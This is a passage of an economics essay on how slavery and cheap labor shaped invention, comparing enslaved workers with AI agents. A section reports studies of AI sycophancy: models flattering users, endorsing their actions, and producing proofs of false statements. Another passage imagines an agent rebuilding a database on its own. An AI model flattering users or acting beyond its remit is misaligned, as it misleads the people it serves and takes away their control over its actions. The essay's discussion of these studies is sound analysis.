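The planters did not welcome these changes. They applied to the Red Cross to have workers sent back, and one of the country's largest cotton plantations set up its own camp and moved its workers there by special train. Land values did not rise in the flooded counties as their farms modernized, which suggests that the new methods were no more profitable for landowners than the old ones. Cheap labor seems to have slowed the adoption of machinery in the Delta without making landowners worse off, and most of the harm fell on the workers.

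*The Shadow of Slavery on Industrial Innovation* (Jung and Yoon, 2022) examines manufacturing after the Civil War. During Reconstruction (1865–1877), federal authority protected freed people's rights in the South, and Black workers gained political influence and some freedom to move and bargain. Southern states later reversed much of this with vagrancy laws, which made it a crime to be unemployed, and anti-enticement laws, which stopped employers from hiring away each other's workers. Counties that once had more slaves applied the anti-enticement laws more heavily.

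In those counties, manufacturing patents declined relative to the rest of the South, but only after Reconstruction ended. The drop was concentrated in industries that needed little skill, and farm patents showed no such pattern. Planters had not chosen at random where to use slaves, so Jung and Yoon repeated the analysis using only the variation in slave use explained by how well the climate suited cotton, tobacco, rice and sugarcane, and got the same result. In the published version, Jung and Yoon (2025) add that industrial workers' benefit from literacy also fell in these counties, which fits a shift towards methods that use unskilled labor.

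The gap appeared only after employers had regained the power to keep labor cheap. This timing counts against the idea that slavery left Southerners with a lasting dislike of invention, because habits or values like that should have produced a gap as soon as the war was over. But Jung and Yoon measure changes over time, so their results don't show how much slavery had already reduced manufacturing patents before 1860.

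### Better cotton

Slaveholders before the Civil War readily adopted other technologies. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, removed the seeds from cotton, which people had previously done by hand. But it also made cotton so profitable that planters wanted far more workers to grow and pick it, so Mao and Wang do not class it as a labor-saving invention. Workers still picked cotton by hand until well into the twentieth century. Every attempt to build a mechanical harvester before the war failed.

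Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, used the records of 142 plantations to collect 704,800 daily observations of how much cotton 6,200 enslaved workers picked. The average amount one person picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, or 2.3 percent a year, much faster than labor productivity grew in the economy as a whole.

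They attribute most of the increase to new varieties of cotton. Planters and breeders adapted large-bolled plants from Mexico to local soils and frosts, which led to higher yields, better fiber and faster picking. Franklee Whartenby had earlier estimated that one of the biggest jumps came in the late 1820s, when a variety called Petit Gulf arrived and a typical day's picking rose from 50 or 60 pounds to between 125 and 150. The British tried hard to get similar results in their colonies but failed.

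In Acemoglu's terms, these varieties were labor-complementary. Cotton had a huge export market, so a plant that was easier to pick made an extra picker more valuable. Slave prices support this, since the real price of a male slave of prime working age rose by 1.9 percent a year from 1804 to 1860, even though cotton was getting cheaper. An owner with a hundred pickers therefore had a strong reason to try a better seed.

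Patent records miss almost all of this because American law did not allow patents on plants until 1930, so patent counts make the South look less inventive than it was. Kallies (2025), in *Chains of Knowledge*, goes further and argues that Georgia's low patenting rate reflects informal innovation learned through experience, not stagnation. That may be true of some trades, but an industry with no innovation would also have no patents. Kallies's argument needs direct evidence of the innovations, which Olmstead and Rhode have for cotton.

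Better seed was not the only source of growth, either. In *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development*, Olmstead attributes half of the growth in cotton output per worker to the movement of labor between regions. By 1840, a worker in the newer cotton regions produced twice as much as a worker in the older ones. Most of the people who moved were forced to march or sold away from their families.

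### Baptist's rival explanation

The historian Edward Baptist thinks that violence, not seed, explains the rise in picking. *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor* (Baptist 2016) describes a system of labor control designed by white people whom the enslaved called "pushing men". Overseers put a fast worker at the front of each group to set the pace, which made it easy to see and punish anyone who fell behind. They also ended customary breaks and meals. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's summary of his argument, planters gave each picker a quota, whipped those who missed it, and kept raising it.

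Baptist defended this explanation in *Correcting an Incorrect "Corrective"*, a 2015 guest post on the history blog The Junto, against a reviewer who had drawn on Olmstead and Rhode's work. In *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism* (2018), Olmstead and Rhode replied that Baptist and two other historians had mishandled evidence.

Better seed seems a more likely explanation than violence for most of the increase. Owners already used whips in 1801, so violence alone could have produced a fourfold rise only if it had become steadily more effective for sixty years. A succession of better varieties would more naturally produce a steady rise. The two could also have worked together, since a planter whose cotton was easier to pick could set a higher quota and punish people for missing it.

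Either way, owners with many workers looked hard for ways to get more out of each one, because a better seed or a method of driving people harder was worth more to someone who owned more workers. This is hard to reconcile with the general claim that slaveholders had no interest in productivity, although they did have little interest in replacing workers.

### Cotton and the missing factories

The success of cotton may also explain why the South had so little manufacturing. In 1860 the South produced $19.61 of manufacturing value per person, compared with $40.66 in the Midwest, which was also mostly agricultural. Sokoloff and Tchakerian (1997), in *Manufacturing Where Agriculture Predominates*, sorted rural counties by what their farms produced. The table shows manufacturing output per person in 1860, in dollars.

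| Main farm product of the county | Rural South | Rural Midwest |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 13.78 | 9.12 |
| Animal products | 13.42 | 13.95 |
| Tobacco | 10.15 | – |
| Corn | 6.23 | 7.31 |
| No specialty | 5.97 | 7.28 |
| Cotton | 4.52 | – |

Southern and Midwestern counties that specialized in the same kind of farming manufactured similar amounts, though the South was ahead in wheat counties. Southern cotton counties manufactured the least. Sokoloff and Tchakerian conclude that cotton's high profits, rather than slavery itself, limited manufacturing in the rural South. They also find that the South's factories, though fewer, were about as productive as the Midwest's.

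Cotton and slavery are hard to separate, however. Slave plantations grew about 95 percent of American cotton in the 1850s, so a comparison that excludes the cotton counties also excludes many of the places that depended most on slaves. The results show that rural manufacturing could do well in a slave state, but not whether the cotton counties would have built more factories if their workers had been free. If cotton was the best use of the land and labor, though, planters gave up little income by leaving manufacturing to others.

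### When the cheap labor is the machine

Cheap workers made machines unprofitable on the plantation, but an AI agent is both the cheap worker and the new machine. An insurer that replaces claims processors with agents is doing what Habakkuk's manufacturers did. Acemoglu finds that technology tends to be labor-saving when machines take over tasks that people used to perform, which describes many uses of agents. High wages should therefore speed up their adoption.

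The concern about stagnation is that once agents do the work, a firm might stop looking for ways to need less of it. Whether it does depends on its total bill, which can rise even as the price per task falls. Suppose a firm pays $1 per task and runs 1,000 tasks a month, for a bill of $1,000. If the price falls 100-fold and use rises 1,000-fold, the firm runs a million tasks at one cent each, and its bill rises to $10,000. An improvement that eliminates a fifth of the tasks would have saved $200 a month before the change and would now save $2,000.

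This result holds only if use grows faster than the price falls. If the firm ran only 50 times as many tasks at the lower price, its bill would drop to $500, and the same improvement would save only $100. Some work will probably follow this second pattern, because a company needs only so many payroll runs or tax returns, however cheap they become. Software testing and research could follow the first, since there is nearly always another test or experiment worth trying.

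The incentive also depends on who pays. A developer bears the cost of computing for all its customers, so a method that cuts the computing per task by even 1 percent can be worth a great deal. A firm that pays by use can see its bill and take steps to reduce it. An individual with a flat monthly subscription saves nothing by using an agent less, at least until reaching the usage limit. The Delta planter was in a similar position in the spring, when he had already hired his workers for the year.

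Cheap agents also make other inputs relatively scarce. If agents can propose hypotheses and analyze data at very little cost, a laboratory may soon have more ideas than it can test. Its progress is then limited by how fast it can run experiments and check the results.

By Hicks's reasoning, this should encourage inventions that save laboratory time and expert attention. Similarly, after the cotton gin had made cleaning fast, picking held back production, and varieties that were easier to pick became more valuable. Automated laboratories and faster ways of checking results could play the same role for agents, because they make each additional agent more useful.

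Cheap agents are more likely to discourage improvements that would remove a task. If a company's employees spend $50,000 worth of time each year filling in purchasing forms, a simpler procedure that costs $20,000 to design and introduce would pay for itself in about five months. But if agents can fill in the forms for $500 a year, the same reform would take 40 years to pay for itself, and the company will probably keep the forms. Similarly, hospitals might never agree on a common format for patient records if agents can translate between the old ones, and a software team might keep patching a program that it should replace.

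The company is right to keep the forms if $500 is their whole cost, just as the British manufacturer was right to turn down the American machine, but often the forms will have other drawbacks. Suppliers may still wait weeks for an approval, and a complicated procedure can hide mistakes even when an agent follows it perfectly. The company has little reason to consider the burden on its suppliers. A government office might have even less reason to simplify a form once most applicants have agents to complete it, although the form would be as hard as ever for anyone without an agent.

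Agents can also make the reform cheaper. If they designed and introduced the simpler procedure for $200, it would again pay for itself in about five months, even with a yearly bill of only $500. They can probably do most of the drafting and software changes for about that much. But the heads of purchasing, finance and legal still have to agree on which approvals to give up, and their time costs as much as before. Where that negotiation is most of the expense, cheap agents make the old procedure more likely to survive.

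## Whether obedient workers share new ideas

Cotton planters were eager to get more out of each worker, but owners who want improvements can still miss the ones their workers know about. People who do a job all day usually notice where effort is wasted. Adam Smith thought slaves had good reason to keep this knowledge to themselves.

### Smith's mechanism

In the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith credited ordinary workmen with inventing many of the machines used in manufacturing. His best-known example is a boy who opened and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy wanted to play with his friends, so he tied a string from the valve's handle to a moving part of the engine, which then worked the valve for him. The story may be a legend, but it illustrates Smith's reasoning. The boy invented something because he wanted to do less work, and he kept the time he saved.

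A slave with the same idea would have needed his owner's permission to change the work, and the owner would have taken the idea as a request to do less. Smith writes in *Book IV* that the slave could expect abuse and perhaps punishment. If the owner did accept the idea, he would keep the gain and give the slave other work. Since speaking up could only hurt him, the slave said nothing. Smith concluded that slave workshops needed more labor to make the same goods, so their goods were more expensive.

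Suppose the owner welcomes a proposal with probability p. Speaking up is worthwhile for the slave if

p × reward > (1 − p) × punishment.

If there is no reward, any risk of punishment keeps a worker quiet. If speaking up brings either a reward he values at 10 or a punishment he values at −5, he should speak whenever the chance of the reward is better than one in three. So Smith's conclusion depends on owners never sharing the gain, and some did.

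Enslaved cotton pickers had even less reason to share new ideas if Edward Baptist is right that planters kept raising their quotas, since anyone who revealed a faster method would soon have had to pick more. Factory workers on piece rates have similarly hidden shortcuts so that managers wouldn't cut the rate. But a free worker can also ask for a raise, take the idea to a competitor or start a business.

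Even in Smith's own account, an owner with silent workers could get ideas from elsewhere, because Smith credited some inventions to machine makers and to people whose occupation was to observe and think. If the owners of the Turkish mines really did ignore the machinery in the Hungarian mines next door, they must have had some reason other than their slaves' silence, such as cheap labor.

### Threats and rewards

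Slave owners relied on threats for some kinds of work and on rewards for others. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, explains this by distinguishing work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care. Fear of pain can make someone haul ore faster, but it also makes people anxious and therefore careless. On this account, we would expect owners to use threats for hauling and rewards for delicate work.

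Mining in Spanish America fits this pattern. In the silver mines of Potosí, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while skilled free men cut it from the rock face. In the Chocó region of Colombia, enslaved miners did the careful work of separating gold from loose gravel, and an unusually large number of them gained their freedom.

Careless workers can also do more expensive damage where they handle valuable property. Fenoaltea estimates that in the American South, the buildings, animals, tools and other property that a worker could damage were worth about $200 per slave, or a quarter of an average slave's price. A Roman slave who cost about 2,000 sesterces could tend about three acres of vines, on which the owner had spent some 10,000. By this reasoning, ruling slaves by fear was riskier in a vineyard than in a cotton field.

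The legal scholar Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci puts more weight on what the owner could observe. In his model in *Slavery and Freedom*, the owner cannot see directly whether a slave has made an effort and has to judge from results. The owner judges correctly with probability q, between one-half and one. A slave who works gets the reward with probability q, and one who doesn't gets it by mistake with probability 1 − q. Working therefore raises his chance of a reward by 2q − 1. If e measures how much he dislikes the effort, the reward must be worth at least e / (2q − 1) to him. The same formula gives the smallest punishment that would make him work.

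Threats cost an owner little when he judges well whether a slave has worked, because he rarely has to carry them out, whereas he has to pay a reward every time the slave works. When he judges badly, he needs harsher punishments and often inflicts them on slaves who did work. A beating can also ruin a slave whom he has paid a lot to buy or train. Rewards cost less overall when their cost to the owner, divided by the cost of punishments that matter as much to the slave, is less than (1 − q) / q, where q is the chance that he judges correctly.

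| How often the owner judges correctly (q) | Smallest effective reward or punishment | Hard workers punished by mistake under threats | Rewards are cheaper if they cost the owner less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1.25 times the cost of the effort | 10 percent | 0.11 times the cost of an equivalent punishment |
| 75 percent | 2 times | 25 percent | 0.33 times |
| 60 percent | 5 times | 40 percent | 0.67 times |

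An owner could easily tell whether a field hand had put in the hours, but he could learn much less about a slave who traded for him in another city, since a bad year might be due to laziness or to a storm at sea. Dari-Mattiacci's model predicts that owners would give such traders large rewards, which matches the Roman pattern. This may not be the only explanation, because a slave who handled money could also more easily save up and buy his freedom.

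Neither model is about invention, but both suggest that Smith's mechanism should be weakest where owners already reward good work. An owner cannot punish a slave for withholding an idea, because he doesn't know the idea exists, but he can reward an idea that works. If he already rewards good work, his slaves have reason to think he might reward ideas too.

### Peculium and the hope of freedom

The usual Roman reward was a peculium, money or property that a slave managed and could often save toward buying freedom. It still legally belonged to the owner, so the slave had to trust him not to take it back.

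Owners also had a commercial reason to grant a slave a peculium, a fund he could manage himself. From the third century BC, Roman magistrates developed rules that let outsiders enforce contracts they had made with a slave. If the slave ran a business on his own, the owner's liability could be limited to the peculium, so the owner could invest in a shop or a trading voyage without risking the rest of his fortune.

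Manumission did not end the owner's claims. A freed slave might owe his former owner services and, if the freedman died childless, half his estate. A physician could forbid his freedmen to practice in competition with him. But many slaves had a realistic hope of freedom. Koops (2020), in *The Practice of Manumission through Negotiated Conditions in Imperial Rome*, finds that the money to buy freedom often came from the peculium and that slaves could apparently meet the terms within years instead of decades, though the evidence is scarce.

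*At the base of Rome's peculium economy* disputes that any of this would have motivated people enslaved by force. It argues that the system rested on free people who sold themselves into slavery and received a peculium as part of the bargain. Some Romans did this to get managerial posts, but Dari-Mattiacci thinks they were probably few. It is also hard to see why only volunteers would have worked for money and freedom, since someone captured in war had at least as much reason to want to be free.

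### Skilled slaves who invented

Rihll identifies seven factors that affect whether slaves and their owners adopt new techniques:

- the skill or care that the work requires
- the workers' motivation
- their technical education
- the money or materials that an innovation requires
- its physical, social and economic benefits
- its physical, social and economic risks
- the mobility of skilled workers and the costs of making deals

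Smith's argument is about motivation and the risk of speaking up. Rihll argues that slaves in Roman workshops and services had both technical skills, learned before or after their enslavement, and the hope of freedom. She concludes that slavery was compatible with technical progress where owners relied on rewards.

She also makes the bolder claim that slavery was the main agent of technology transfer and innovation in the ancient world. Few free people moved far from home, but slave traders carried craftsmen across borders. Rihll notes that slavery also concentrated them in large cities and royal capitals. Her claim is plausible for the transfer of techniques, because a potter who practices his trade in a new city will reveal some of his methods whether he wants to or not. It is less convincing for invention, because the wars that supplied the slaves also destroyed workshops and killed people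 who might have invented more at home, including Archimedes when Rome took Syracuse in 212 BC.

Few ancient texts credit slaves with inventions, but the philosopher Seneca's ninetieth letter attributes window panes, heating pipes in bath walls, and shorthand to the lowest kind of slave. Seneca was arguing that such devices were beneath a philosopher, so he may have exaggerated how lowly the inventors were. Still, he expected his readers to find slave inventors believable.

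### Ned's plow and the Attorney General

By August 1857, an enslaved blacksmith named Ned in Pike County, Mississippi, had invented a combined plow and scraper for cotton fields. It scraped both sides of a ridge at once and plowed the space between ridges. According to HistoryNet, it let one worker with two horses do the work of four workers with four mules. Ned's owner, a planter and lawyer named Oscar Stuart, thought he could sell the invention.

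According to *Race and Selective Legal Memory* (Swanson, 2020), Stuart could have claimed under oath that he had invented the plow himself, as other slaveholders had probably done with their slaves' inventions, and he would almost certainly have received a patent. Instead he named Ned as the inventor, because he wanted a ruling that an owner had property in "the fruits of the mind" of a slave.

The Patent Office refused. *Invention of a Slave* (Frye, 2018) explains that the law required an oath from the inventor. Stuart could not swear to be the inventor, and Ned, as a slave, could not take an oath at all. On June 10, 1858, Attorney General Jeremiah Black upheld the refusal, agreeing in his *Letter from the Attorney General to Secretary of the Interior* that nobody could patent "a machine invented by a slave, though it be new and useful". The Patent Office also turned down Senator Jefferson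 Davis, who had applied on his brother Joseph's behalf to patent a boat propeller invented by Benjamin Montgomery, a man Joseph owned. In 1861 the Confederacy, with Davis as president, passed a patent law that let slaveholders claim such inventions.

The ruling probably did little to discourage invention, because it came less than three years before the war and Stuart opened a factory to make the plow anyway. One satisfied farmer wrote to him that the invention disproved the abolitionists' claim that slavery stunted the minds of the enslaved.

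Ned's case contradicts Smith on one point, because Stuart welcomed a device that saved his slaves' labor. What Ned gained is less clear, since everything known about him comes from Stuart, who threatened to punish him if he contacted the Patent Office himself. By contrast, Benjamin Bradley, an enslaved man in Maryland, invented a steam engine in the 1840s, sold it and bought his freedom with the money.

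These men were unusual. Ned was a skilled craftsman, and Joseph Davis had let Montgomery use his library and run the plantation store. They were also the kind of workers whom Fenoaltea and Dari-Mattiacci would expect owners to reward. A field hand who thought of a better way to hoe and kept quiet about it would have left no record, so we cannot judge from a handful of known inventors how many ideas owners never heard. Smith was probably right about gangs of laborers working under threat but wrong about slaves in general.

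### Agents need no share of the gain

Smith's mechanism mostly doesn't apply to AI agents. An agent may well notice wasted effort in its work, and it doesn't need a share of the savings to point it out. It also has no leisure to protect, so a user who hears that half of a report is unnecessary has no reason to suspect the agent of laziness. Patent law still has a gap like the one Stuart discovered, since a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be an inventor. That may reduce what the owner of an inventive machine can earn, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to withhold ideas.

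AI models also produced major mathematical discoveries in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős that most specialists believed. Erdős had proposed that, among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, for infinitely many values of n and some fixed δ greater than zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ could be 0.014.

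OpenAI was testing the general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The resulting paper has no human co-authors, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) points out, though a researcher ran the model and two others checked the proof. The model applied known tools from algebraic number theory to a geometric question where nobody expected them to help. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the model did not invent "something fundamentally new". According to Quanta Magazine, human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

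In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn the coordinates of one point into those of another. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its derivatives. As Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), this determinant is nonzero everywhere exactly when the map can be reversed in the neighborhood of every point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is also constant, another polynomial map can reverse the entire map. Alpöge's counterexample is a three-dimensional map. Within a day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had confirmed it with a proof-checking program, as reported in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

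The 3SUM problem in theoretical computer science is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the usual methods take about n² steps. Finding the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network (APSP) takes about n³. Researchers had long assumed that nobody could lower these exponents, and they used the assumption to argue that many other problems were hard. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month. The practical gain is tiny, since for a billion numbers the lower exponent alone saves less than 2 percent of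 the steps. But the assumption was wrong, and researchers will have to reconsider the results that relied on it.

These discoveries are strong evidence that a worker can be both compliant and inventive. All three also came from inside AI developers. An Anthropic employee made one, and the other two used models that were not yet public, so a firm that rents agents may have to wait for the same ability.

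### Unwelcome corrections

Agents may still keep quiet about things their users don't want to hear. Developers train models partly on people's judgments of which answer is better, so if people prefer flattery, models can learn sycophancy, which means putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Users can discourage disagreement by giving low ratings to answers that contradict them, much as Smith's master discouraged suggestions by punishing the slave who made them.

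Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven models on people's accounts of their own behavior. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human respondents did. In follow-up experiments, participants rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. A developer competing for individual users therefore has a commercial reason to tolerate some flattery.

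AI models sometimes accept a user's false claims even in mathematics. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered competition problems to make the statements false and then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false statement 29 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a mathematician in 2025 who asked for a proof of a false conjecture could easily have received a convincing one when he needed a counterexample.

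Too much disagreement is also a problem. A few days after the Jacobian result, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that there was no counterexample and that the problem remained open. This is one anecdote, but a developer that simply trained its models to contradict people more often would get more replies like Claude's.

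An AI's sycophancy is easier to work around than a slave's fear. A user can ask for the strongest objections to a plan without revealing whose plan it is, or have a second agent look for errors. A firm can test agents on plans with known flaws and reward managers who act on the warnings. These methods only work if the owner wants to hear the answer, and an executive who punishes employees for bad news may not want to hear it from an agent either.

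### Ideas nobody asked for

In 2026 the models were solving problems that people had given them. OpenAI chose the Erdős problems, and Alpöge, announcing the Jacobian counterexample, credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question that led to it. OpenAI expects people to keep choosing which problems matter. So we can't tell from these discoveries how often an agent doing routine work will propose something its user had not thought to ask about.

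Developers have good reason to limit an AI agent's initiative. An agent that rebuilds a database overnight because it thinks the design is bad could do serious damage, even if the design really is bad. But the agent can report the problem without touching the database. A firm that instructs its agents to report such problems would get many of the ideas that Smith thought slaves held back.

A manager might get too many suggestions. If 500 agents each made one a day and each took five minutes to judge, a day's suggestions would take almost 42 hours to review. Other agents could sort them first, but they might throw out the unusual ones. The master in Smith's example could not tell a useful proposal from an excuse, and a manager with hundreds of plausible suggestions would have similar trouble telling which are useful.

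Science already has this problem. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". The cap applies equally to careful and careless papers, so it saves moderators time but doesn't help them find the best work.

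### Many copies of one adviser

The *Nature* article *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics studied and 22 percent less engagement among scientists. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws research toward areas that already have plenty of data.

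The study probably overstates the personal gains, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner. Much of the AI in the study was older machine learning, which did not propose ideas or follow instructions as agents do, so the narrowing has little to do with obedience.

An experiment with language models points to another cause. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), some writers received story ideas from a model and others worked alone. Readers judged the assisted stories more creative, but those stories were also more alike than the ones written without help.

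Roman slavery may have had the opposite effect. If Rihll is right, it brought together craftsmen from many places who had learned different techniques. A thousand copies of one AI model, by contrast, all have the same training. That training is very broad, as the link between number theory and geometry showed, but the copies may all overlook the same possibility.

A firm can use models from several developers, or tell its agents to start from different assumptions. An individual scientist has less reason to do so, since crowded topics bring more citations. The public bodies that pay for much basic research are better placed to support neglected topics, because they benefit from a discovery whoever makes it.

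## Wealth held in workers instead of land, towns and schools

Roads and schools benefit many people who did not pay for them. A landowner may pay for them anyway, because they raise the value of his land. Southern planters held much of their wealth in enslaved people, whom they could move or sell elsewhere. Some economic historians think this is why the South invested less in transport, towns and schools than the North. If they are right, planters could do well while the region around them fell behind.

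### Movable property

In *Slavery and American Economic Development*, the economic historian Gavin Wright distinguishes slavery as a way of organizing work from slavery as a set of property rights. Historians had mostly debated the organization of work, for example whether slave plantations were more efficient than free farms. Wright puts more weight on the property rights, which let owners take slaves anywhere slavery was legal, give them any task, accumulate them as wealth, sell them or leave them to their heirs.

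Because owners could move slaves, a slave's price depended on what his labor could earn anywhere in the South. A new railroad might double the price of land near a Georgia town, but a slave there would still sell for about as much as in Mississippi. Wright explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States* that planters therefore had little reason to campaign for better transport or more settlers. They also brought their own workers to clear new land.

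Northern landowners needed settlers, because land in an empty county was worth little. They joined city merchants in pushing for turnpikes, canals and railroads. New York's legislature approved the Erie Canal in 1817, and the canal's success led other states to build their own.

Planters owned land too, which complicates this argument. Suppose a canal raises land values by 20 percent, and the state pays for it with a one-time tax of 5 percent on all property. A northern farmer with $5,000 in land gains $1,000 and pays $250. A planter with the same land and $20,000 in slaves also gains $1,000 but pays $1,250, so he opposes the canal. If the state taxed only land at the same rate, both men would come out $750 ahead. Wright's argument is stronger where slaveholders paid tax on their slaves or expected to pay most of the bill. Bleakley and Rhode note that planters did pay most of the South's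 property taxes. A planter who expected to move his slaves to fresh land in ten years also had less reason to care about the local school.

Slaveholders also had their own reason to keep labor scarce, because more slaves would have lowered the price of each one, whereas newcomers to the North made land there more valuable. The blog Conversable Economist, summarizing a 2020 article by Wright, gives the example of Mississippi's 1861 convention, where delegates voted 84 to 14 to leave the Union and then 66 to 13 against reopening the African slave trade.

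### Whether slaves crowded out other capital

Almost half of the Confederacy's wealth was in enslaved people, according to History News Network's *What new research on slave-owning dynasties tell us*. When a planter bought a slave from someone in the region, the savings moved to the seller and could still build factories. If he paid his neighbor $1,000, for example, the neighbor could put that $1,000 into a sawmill. Money did leave the region when planters bought slaves from overseas, but Congress banned that trade from 1808.

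Ransom and Sutch (1988), in *Capitalists Without Capital*, make a better version of the argument, that owning slaves reduced the need to save. People save partly to reach a certain level of wealth, for instance to live on in old age, and rising slave prices brought owners closer to that level even if they saved nothing. According to figures Bleakley and Rhode cite, the average price of a slave rose from $377 in 1850 to $778 in 1860. At those prices, an owner who held 20 slaves throughout the decade saw their value rise from $7,540 to $15,560. If he wanted $20,000 in total, he needed $12,460 of other property in 1850 but only $4,440 in 1860.

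*The Economics of African American Slavery* (Sutch, 2018) points out that births also added to slaveholders' wealth. Under free labor, the same workers would have kept their own earnings and nobody could have counted them as property, so anyone who wanted to be rich would have had to build or buy something else.

However, the effect on Southern investment was probably modest. Sutch puts the usual return on slaves at 6 to 8 percent a year, about the same as on other investments, so a factory expected to earn more should still have attracted money. Planters could borrow against their slaves to build one. Interest rates were similar in the North and South, which suggests outside lenders would have financed a Southern railroad that looked profitable. If slaveholders saved less, the main result may have been that outsiders owned more of the South's railroads and factories. Wright's argument about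 what planters wanted from government doesn't depend on a shortage of savings.

### Land prices at the border

If slavery made a place less attractive to live in, land should have been cheaper there, because workers and money could leave but land could not. Bleakley and Rhode therefore concentrated on land when they compared the free and slave sides of the border. They looked at counties that touched the border, nearby counties that did not, all counties within 150 miles, and all counties within 300 miles. In each group they estimated the jump at the border, after allowing for gradual change from east to west and, in the wider groups, with distance from the border.

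On the slave side, farmers had cleared or otherwise improved about 13 percentage points less of their land, and an acre of farmland was worth about $11 less. Bleakley and Rhode put the gap in land values at about 55 percent and the gap in population at almost 50 percent. Both figures appear to be differences in logarithms, which overstate large gaps. In ordinary percentages, each gap is closer to 40 percent.

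Buildings and cleared fields explain part of the gap in land values. Bleakley and Rhode attribute most of the rest to higher wages on the slave side. Suppose a farm produces $100 after other costs, of which $70 goes to labor, $25 to the landowner and $5 to the owner of the equipment. If wages rise by 10 percent, labor costs $7 more and the landowner is left with $18, a drop of 28 percent. A fairly small wage premium for working in a slave state could therefore make land there much cheaper.

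Migrants also preferred the free side. Bleakley and Rhode counted male heads of household who had moved to the border counties from farther away. Sixty-nine percent of those from the North, 58 percent of those from abroad and 59 percent of those from other slave states had settled on the free side. Those from slave states knew what a slave society was like, so their choice was probably an informed one.

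Joseph Francis has challenged the claim that these gaps were as old as the country. In *P-Values on the Free-Slave State Border* (2024), he tried to reproduce Bleakley and Rhode's results and found a consistent population gap only from 1840. His estimates show a large gap in 1790 in most groups of counties, but no reliable gap from 1800 to 1820. He did reproduce the gaps of 1860, as well as the gaps in farm values in 1850 and 1860.

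This weakens one of Bleakley and Rhode's supporting arguments. They took the early gap as evidence that worn-out soil did not cause it, since soil takes time to wear out. But they also found larger gaps in farm values where the soil was less prone to erosion, which still counts against the soil explanation. A gap that opened late would also fit Wright's account, because public works and schools take decades to affect settlement, but it would fit growing hostility to slavery among migrants equally well.

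### Land that free farmers avoided

Francis argued in 2025 that slavery raised the value of land in the Deep South, the cotton states from South Carolina to Texas. By 1900, farm values in a county where half the people had been enslaved in 1860 had fallen by roughly 40 percent relative to free-state counties, while those in a slave-state county with no slaves had, if anything, gained. The war alone doesn't easily explain why the losses were so closely related to slavery or lasted so long.

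His explanation is that slaveholders could force people to work where free farmers would not go. Growing a bushel of corn took about six hours of labor in the Deep South and two in the Midwest. Growing cotton and trading it for corn took a little over four hours a bushel, still about twice as long as in the Midwest. Malaria was also more common in the areas with the most slaves.

Some free farmers would probably have come anyway. After the Civil War, merchants and railroads reached the Piedmont, the hilly country between the Appalachians and the coastal plain, and white farmers there became the largest source of new cotton. This supports Wright's view that poor transport had kept free farmers out of the cotton economy. But the Piedmont was healthier than the Mississippi lowlands, so it is weaker evidence about the places Francis has in mind.

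Land prices do not support Francis's further conclusion that slavery made the United States richer. Land in the Deep South was valuable partly because its owners could force people to work on it, and those people could have produced more elsewhere. In *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) estimate the lost output with a model of the whole economy in 1860. When the slaves in the model are free to choose where to live, what to do and how hard to work, farm output falls by 5.4 percent, but manufacturing grows by 26.5 percent and total output rises by 9.1 percent.

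In the same model, emancipation wipes out the slaveholders' profits and makes people who were already free 0.7 percent worse off, because they face more competition for good jobs. Allen and colleagues leave out many wider effects of slavery, so their estimate does not test Wright's argument about roads and schools. But it is consistent with Francis's account of who gained. Planters in the Deep South had no financial reason to regret slavery, even if it made the country poorer. Landowners near the northern border may have had one, since legal slavery deterred free settlers who would have bought or rented their land.

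### Schools and railroads

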